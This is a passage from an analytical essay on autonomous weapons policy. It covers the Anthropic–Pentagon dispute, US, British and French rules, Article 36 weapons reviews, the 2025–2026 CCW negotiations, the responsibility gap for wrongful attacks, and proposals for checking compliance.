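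On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. According to the Lieber Institute, that agreement refers to existing policy requirements for human control. The directive is now due for a rewrite, so how much protection this reference gives depends on whether the contract fixes the policy as it stood at signing. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate supply-chain designation while the case went on.

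The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces fight. A commander can't stop in the middle of an operation to ask whether a company approves, and a supplier that can withdraw its software has power over the outcome. Bondar and Mande similarly argue that the government should own its command software, to protect it from "CEO-level decisions". The war with Iran supported the worry about dependence, because it began one day after the order to stop using Anthropic's products, while Maven still contained Claude.

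Anthropic's case was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital for defence, but argued that today's AI models aren't reliable enough to control them. The company seems to be right about reliability. Nobody has published anything close to 3,000 error-free trials of a language model choosing targets in realistic conditions. "Any lawful use" is also a weaker limit than it appears, because American policy permits autonomous weapons and no American law requires a person to approve each attack.

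A supplier's restriction is a poor substitute for testing. It binds only that supplier's product, so the Pentagon can turn to a competitor, as it did. It has no effect on open-source software such as the YOLOv5 network that Russia's V2U reportedly runs. A private company also can't easily judge a particular weapon, because it usually doesn't see the test results, the orders or the place where the weapon will fight. But its engineers may know better than anyone how the model fails, and the Pentagon would gain more from requiring the company to disclose those failures than from punishing it for a contract clause.

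American policy has since moved further against such restrictions. The June memorandum requires the government to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the armed forces depend on, disable it, or materially change it without approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy, but may grant exceptions of up to a year.

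Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. This reading goes a little beyond the text, which refers to repeated conduct, not what a company wants. A company with a standing ban on fully autonomous weapons would still be taking a serious risk. The part about secret changes is easier to defend, because an update the army doesn't know about would invalidate its tests, whatever the supplier's motives.

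### How Britain and France draw the line

The British Ministry of Defence published its main rulebook for military AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers all of the ministry's AI, from office software to weapons. Each part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, not only before its first use. JSP 936 also covers systems that the American directive leaves out because they aren't weapons, such as a program that only recommends targets. Because its scope is broad, however, it contains less guidance on the particular problems of a weapon that selects its own targets.

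Since 2022, Britain's policy on those weapons has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in identifying, selecting and attacking targets. People can meet this requirement by supervising the weapons live or by setting limits beforehand. The phrase is about as flexible as the American one, and neither requires a person to approve every shot.

France has renounced fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its defence ethics committee defined these narrowly in 2021, as weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework and act without any human command assessing the situation. The committee classed weapons that identify and attack targets by themselves, within limits of time and area set by a commander, as "partially autonomous", and France may use these under certain conditions.

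A drone that searches a 2-kilometre square for 15 minutes and attacks the first rocket launcher it recognises would count as autonomous under US policy and need the approval of three senior officials. France would probably class it as partially autonomous, and so could field it without breaking a promise never to field fully autonomous weapons.

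## International rules and responsibility for wrongful attacks

International humanitarian law binds every side in a war, including governments that never say what weapons they field, whereas a national policy binds only the government that wrote it. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so for now states apply the general duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution, and a duty to examine new weapons before using them.

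### Legal reviews of new weapons

The duty to examine new weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. A state that develops or buys a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers usually work through questions like these:

1. Does a treaty ban this kind of weapon?
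2. Does it cause soldiers unnecessary suffering?
3. Can its users direct it at a military target and limit its effects?
4. In which places or for which uses does the answer change?

An ordinary explosive drone passes the first two easily. If the drone searches for its own targets, the other two depend on its software, so the lawyers need the engineers' test results. Because the share of wrong targets rises sharply where military objects are rare, reviewers could approve a drone for use against a military column at the front and forbid its use in a city.

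Reviews are a limited safeguard. The state that wants the weapon conducts the review and doesn't have to publish it. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not joined the protocol, though the United States reviews weapons under its own policy. An army that updates its drones every two weeks would need 26 reviews a year if every update changed how the drones choose targets. A review also covers only a weapon's expected use, so it can't establish whether a commander looked at the target area before a particular launch.

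### The dispute over new rules

The United States and Russia say that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia said it did not see "any convincing arguments" for new restrictions, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. It called human control important but wanted each state to decide how to exercise it, and it argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Jurist reports that the United States prefers voluntary norms to treaty bans. Le Poidevin reports that India and Turkey take a similar view of existing law, and that the United States has formally approached at least six governments for support.

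This position has some merit. The duty to distinguish civilians from fighters is older than military aircraft and applies to them without a special treaty. Detailed rules about software could also become outdated before enough states ratified them, and they would mainly restrain states that obey treaties.

But these duties are general. A commander, a ministry lawyer and a judge could all agree that attackers must take feasible precautions and still disagree about whether a drone that is wrong one time in ten may search a town. Austria warned the same meeting about "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Existing law is clear enough to condemn someone who deliberately sends a drone to kill civilians, but it is much less useful to an engineer who needs to know when the drone must break off.

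If the Ukrainian findings about the attack in Zaporizhzhia are right, nobody could control the drone after launch. Russia's position would still let it argue that an operator exercised human control by programming the route. That argument would be hard to refute because there is no agreed rule on what control requires.

### What the Red Cross would ban

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricts the rest. The first ban would cover unpredictable weapons, whose effects their users can't anticipate and limit. The second would cover weapons that target people. For the second ban, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) suggests prohibiting weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning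 them.

The paper gives three main reasons for the second ban:

- The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.
- Police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort.
- Armed groups and criminals might acquire or modify them.

The first reason is the most convincing, because surrender is a change in a person's intent, which software has to infer from posture and movement. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on 3 December, argues for this ban again.

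For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would permit only targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. Its paper gives the example of a civilian bus, which may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers but is protected once it returns to ordinary service. A tank's status doesn't change in this way. Under this rule, an army could not send a drone to search for and attack warehouses, bridges or gas stations. It could still attack them lawfully with weapons that people aim, so it would give up fairly little.

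The rule would not prevent recognition errors, such as attacking a fuel truck that looks like a rocket launcher. Such bans also may not last when countries feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the mine treaty because of the danger from Russia.

### From the December draft to the September text

States discuss these proposals under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on "elements of an instrument", a list of points that a future agreement might contain. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) is the draft as it stood on 18 December 2025. The group adopted its final report, which is not binding, by consensus on 4 September 2026.

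| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | What changed by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention | The parts need only be "operating together", and the system must be capable of engaging a target in a way that causes death |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
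| Permitted targets | Military objects only | The July draft no longer had this restriction |
| Making and selling | States refrain from making or transferring weapons that can't comply with IHL | The chair deleted this on 3 September |
| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | States "must", according to Turkey's statement on the last day |
| Testing | Includes realistic simulations | Delegations argued over the word "realistic" |
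| Investigation | States must have effective ways to investigate, report and act on possible violations | The chair apparently shortened this on 3 September |

The new definition is in paragraph 25 of the report. Before the group adopted it, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said for the record that what matters is "what a system is capable of doing", not its purpose, according to another United Nations transcript. That is broader than the American definition. A drone like the Altius, which can do more than its procedures allow, may count as autonomous under the group's definition even if its operator approves every attack. A ship's gun that fires only at missiles may also count, because it could hit a crewed aircraft.

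The definition may be too broad. The legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in EJIL: Talk! that the earlier phrase "functionally integrated" excluded equipment that a weapon doesn't need, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The new wording covers parts that merely operate together, which could include many of the sensors on a military network, and the combination may change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the definition could require states to include an ordinary sensor in an Article 36 review because it might feed data to an autonomous weapon. The chair said the two phrases mean the same thing, but Sari doubts this.

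The chair also explained that a weapon falls outside the definition if planners have picked a particular target or formation, but not if they have given it only a category of target. The drone in Zaporizhzhia would therefore count as autonomous if it chose among the propane tanks, while the Bumblebee at Borysivka would not, because its pilot chose the building. The explanation doesn't cover cases where a chosen tank formation scatters before the drones arrive. Delegations also argued over whether people must determine the moment of the attack as well as the target. One delegation objected that the "critical targeting judgment" comes earlier, when a person chooses what to attack (United Nations transcript).

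The December draft limited the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, the chair said on 3 September that part of the paragraph on control was essentially in line with the group's 2023 report, which asks states to limit target types, duration, area and scale. These limits therefore probably remained at least until the last day.

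The December draft also called for weapons that people can deactivate in time, or that destroy or disable themselves. The second option matters most for a jammed drone, which can't receive an order to stop but can carry a timer that ends its search after 15 minutes. The chair presented the adopted report a week later and mentioned measures for exercising human control, but didn't list them. Delegations were still changing the text on the last night, so the adopted document, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is the one to use for the exact clauses on area, duration, deactivation or investigation.

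### Did diplomats remove "predictable" and "reliable"?

American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards from the draft U.N. agreement during roughly 15 hours of talks with the cameras off, the Washington Post reported, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. The deletions reportedly included requirements that weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, a duty to consider ethics, and a requirement that people verify targets identified by AI before a strike.

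The drafts and speeches support the account of the two words. Neither word is in the December draft, but the ICRC's paper shows that the July draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. On 3 September, Armenia welcomed safeguards "concerning reliability and bias" in the chair's newest version. In the final session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to preserve the same four terms. A week later, the chair's summary of the adopted text said only that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. The summary may have left things out, so this isn't proof, but all the evidence is consistent with the words having been deleted in the last day and a half.

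The ethics claim is also plausible, because the December draft included a clause asking for "due regard for ethical considerations" that could have been removed.

The claim about verifying targets is harder to match to a text, because the December draft has no rule that a person must check each target before a strike. Such a rule would be odd in a document about weapons that attack without human intervention. The nearest clause calls for a human to assess the legal obligations, especially regarding the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets. The Post's sources may have described this clause loosely, or a later draft may have been stricter.

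A delegation could want to change the words in good faith. One said on 2 September that the terms have separate technical meanings, and that a weapon should be "sufficiently or adequately" predictable and explainable to inform human judgment, according to a United Nations transcript. An army may be able to predict that a drone will choose the wrong target in 2% of cases, but not which truck it will hit. A strict reading of "predictable" would rule out that drone, while a loose one would allow it. Defining "predictable" would have dealt with this problem better than deleting the word.

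Austria blamed the late changes on "a few delegations" without naming them. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told Reuters that the text had been "substantially diluted in the last hours", as Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reports. Human Rights Watch was disappointed in the result but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, according to its *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

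States can interpret even the stronger wording differently. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations, that "must" refers only to duties a state already has, and that control doesn't mean constant direct control. Other governments may hold similar views without saying so. The text is therefore better evidence of what wording states can accept than of what they have agreed to do.

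### How consensus gave objectors a veto

States next had to decide whether to turn these elements into a treaty. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by 2026, according to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In October 2026 seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru then suggested 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

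On 29 October, 163 countries in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons. Such resolutions aren't binding, but the vote showed broad support for international controls.

The CCW doesn't vote in this way. It decides by consensus, so one objecting state can stop the other 127. At the CCW's Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, a clear majority at first backed negotiations on a binding protocol. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows what happened to the wording:

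1. By Thursday evening, brackets surrounded the main parts of the proposal, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
2. On Friday afternoon, the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand.
3. During the night, this became a protocol again, then an instrument with a "presumption" that it would be a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
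4. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

The result is a mandate to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether it will be legally binding. Jurist reports that Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

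The bargaining was lopsided because a state that wants no treaty loses nothing when talks fail. The majority preferred each weaker version of the mandate to no mandate at all, so it kept making concessions. The new mandate doesn't change this imbalance, and the same states can refuse a binding protocol in 2028.

Outlets differ on who blocked the treaty mandate. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, names only Russia. Jurist's report attributes the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. Løvold's headline names both countries, but he writes that Russia refused the word "negotiate", reportedly because its delegates had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. These accounts are compatible if both governments weakened the text during the week and Russia made the last refusal. Much of the bargaining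 was private, so reporters had to rely on what delegates told them.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), as governments did with the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions after CCW talks disappointed them. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or are open to negotiating one. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could come sooner and cover more. It would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined, but it might make their suppliers and allies more cautious.

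### Who is responsible when nobody chose the victim

A treaty would say what armies may do, but someone also has to answer for attacks that go wrong. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that with autonomous weapons there may be nobody whom it would be fair to blame. He takes it as a condition of fighting justly that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. Then he goes through the candidates:

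- **The programmers** may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and they can't control what a system does after it has learned from experience.
- **The commander** ordered the mission but did not choose the target. The more the weapon decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choice.
- **The machine** can't suffer, so punishing it would mean nothing.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. Writers on the subject call the problem the responsibility gap.

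His argument works best for a weapon that keeps learning or roams widely. It is weaker for today's searching drones, because an army can measure their error rate. A commander who sends out 50 drones, each with a known 10% chance of attacking a wrong target, can expect about five wrong attacks. The chance that all 50 choose correctly is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The commander therefore knows that someone will probably die in a wrong attack, though not who, and it seems fair to hold a person responsible for taking that risk. If nobody measured the error rate, responsibility moves towards the officials who fielded the drones without testing them.

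The responsibility gap is also older than autonomous weapons. People planned and carried out the 2021 strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody for it. Sparrow could answer that the Kabul strike at least involved people who might have been to blame and whom investigators could question.

Several replies to Sparrow rely on command responsibility, the law that makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This law fits autonomous weapons badly because a drone has no criminal intent and so can't commit the underlying crime. Prosecutors would do better to charge the commander directly with launching an unlawful attack. They would then have to prove what the commander knew, and courts have not agreed on whether recklessness is enough for every such crime.

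States can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do and may require it to pay compensation for violations. But many lawyers think an honest and reasonable mistake about a target isn't a violation. If an army tested its drone well and set sensible limits, the state could therefore owe no compensation when the drone kills a family by mistake.

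In *War Torts* (2016), the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that autonomous weapons may cause serious violations of IHL without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, which leaves nobody to prosecute. A tort is a civil wrong, usually remedied by compensation. To close this gap, Crootof would make the state answer for such violations much as a company answers for harm from a dangerous activity like blasting. Under the strictest version, victims wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

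Each route needs different evidence.

| Route | What someone has to prove | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Charging the commander directly | The commander intended the unlawful attack or, in some courts, recklessly accepted the risk | Orders, test results, earlier incident reports, maps and pictures available before launch |
| Command responsibility | A subordinate committed a crime, and the commander knew or should have known and did not act | The same records, plus evidence of the subordinate's intent |
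| State responsibility under existing law | The state's forces launched the weapon, and the attack broke a legal duty | Wreckage, launch records, evidence of the precautions taken |
| War torts | The state's weapon caused a serious violation | Wreckage, launch records, evidence from the site |

War tort claims require the least proof from victims, which helps because victims rarely have access to an army's files. They still have to show whose drone carried out the attack, which is often difficult.

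States sometimes pay without accepting blame. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranians killed on the airliner that the USS Vincennes had shot down, but did not admit legal liability. The Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023, records claims for losses caused by Russia's invasion. A family bereaved by a drone strike in Zaporizhzhia doesn't need to show who programmed the drone or whether it was autonomous. The register only records claims, and the money to pay them still has to be found.

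Liability could also encourage armies to test more, but only to the extent that their mistakes are discovered. Suppose a state pays $1 million for each wrongful attack that victims prove, and a software improvement costs $300,000 for each wrongful attack it prevents. If victims can prove every attack, the improvement saves the state money. If they can prove only one in ten, each wrongful attack costs the state $100,000 on average, and leaving the software alone is cheaper. The dollar amounts are invented, but reporters found that the discovery rate in Iraq was no better than one in ten.

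### Checking a rule about software

Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite pictures and take samples at a chemical plant, but they have no comparable way to count autonomous drones, because autonomy can be a software setting. A state could show inspectors a drone that needs an operator's consent and load different software an hour after they leave. Governments would also be reluctant to hand over the code, because an enemy could use it to design better disguises.

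A missing radio link is one of the few useful physical signs that a drone chose its own target, but it isn't proof, so investigators also need to recover the software. Even the software can be ambiguous, because a drone needs a label for people whether it is meant to attack them or avoid them. The two versions may differ by one line in the list of permitted targets.

The broad definition in paragraph 25 partly avoids this problem, because inspectors would have to establish only what a weapon can do, not how somebody has set it. But a ban based on capability would also cover a huge number of drones whose operators do approve every attack. A rule about use would be fairer to those operators but much harder to check.

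Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check use after the event in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). It relies on a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes completely if anyone alters the file. Simplified, it works like this:

1. For each attack, the army stores the video the operator saw, the operator's commands and the time.
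2. It computes a hash of this record and promptly deposits the hash with an outside body. The hash reveals nothing about the attack.
3. If someone later questions the attack, the army releases the record to investigators.
4. The investigators compute the hash again. If it matches, nobody has changed the record since the deposit.

Depositing a record of each attack at the time would make it hard for an army to invent an operator's approval months later. The record would not show whether the operator had looked carefully, and the army could still fake it at the time or deposit nothing. Investigators could notice a missing record only if they already knew about the attack. The scheme also suits piloted drones better than drones that search for their own targets, which cause the most concern. The searching drones destroy themselves while out of radio contact, so there is no operator's approval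 to record. For them, the army could deposit the launch order, the software version and the limits on area and time.

A rule can be useful even if nobody can check for violations in advance. Armies have largely kept to the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which has no inspection system. But those lasers offered armies little that other weapons didn't. Autonomous drones can keep attacking after jamming has cut their links to their operators, so a government that secretly broke a ban on them would gain far more.
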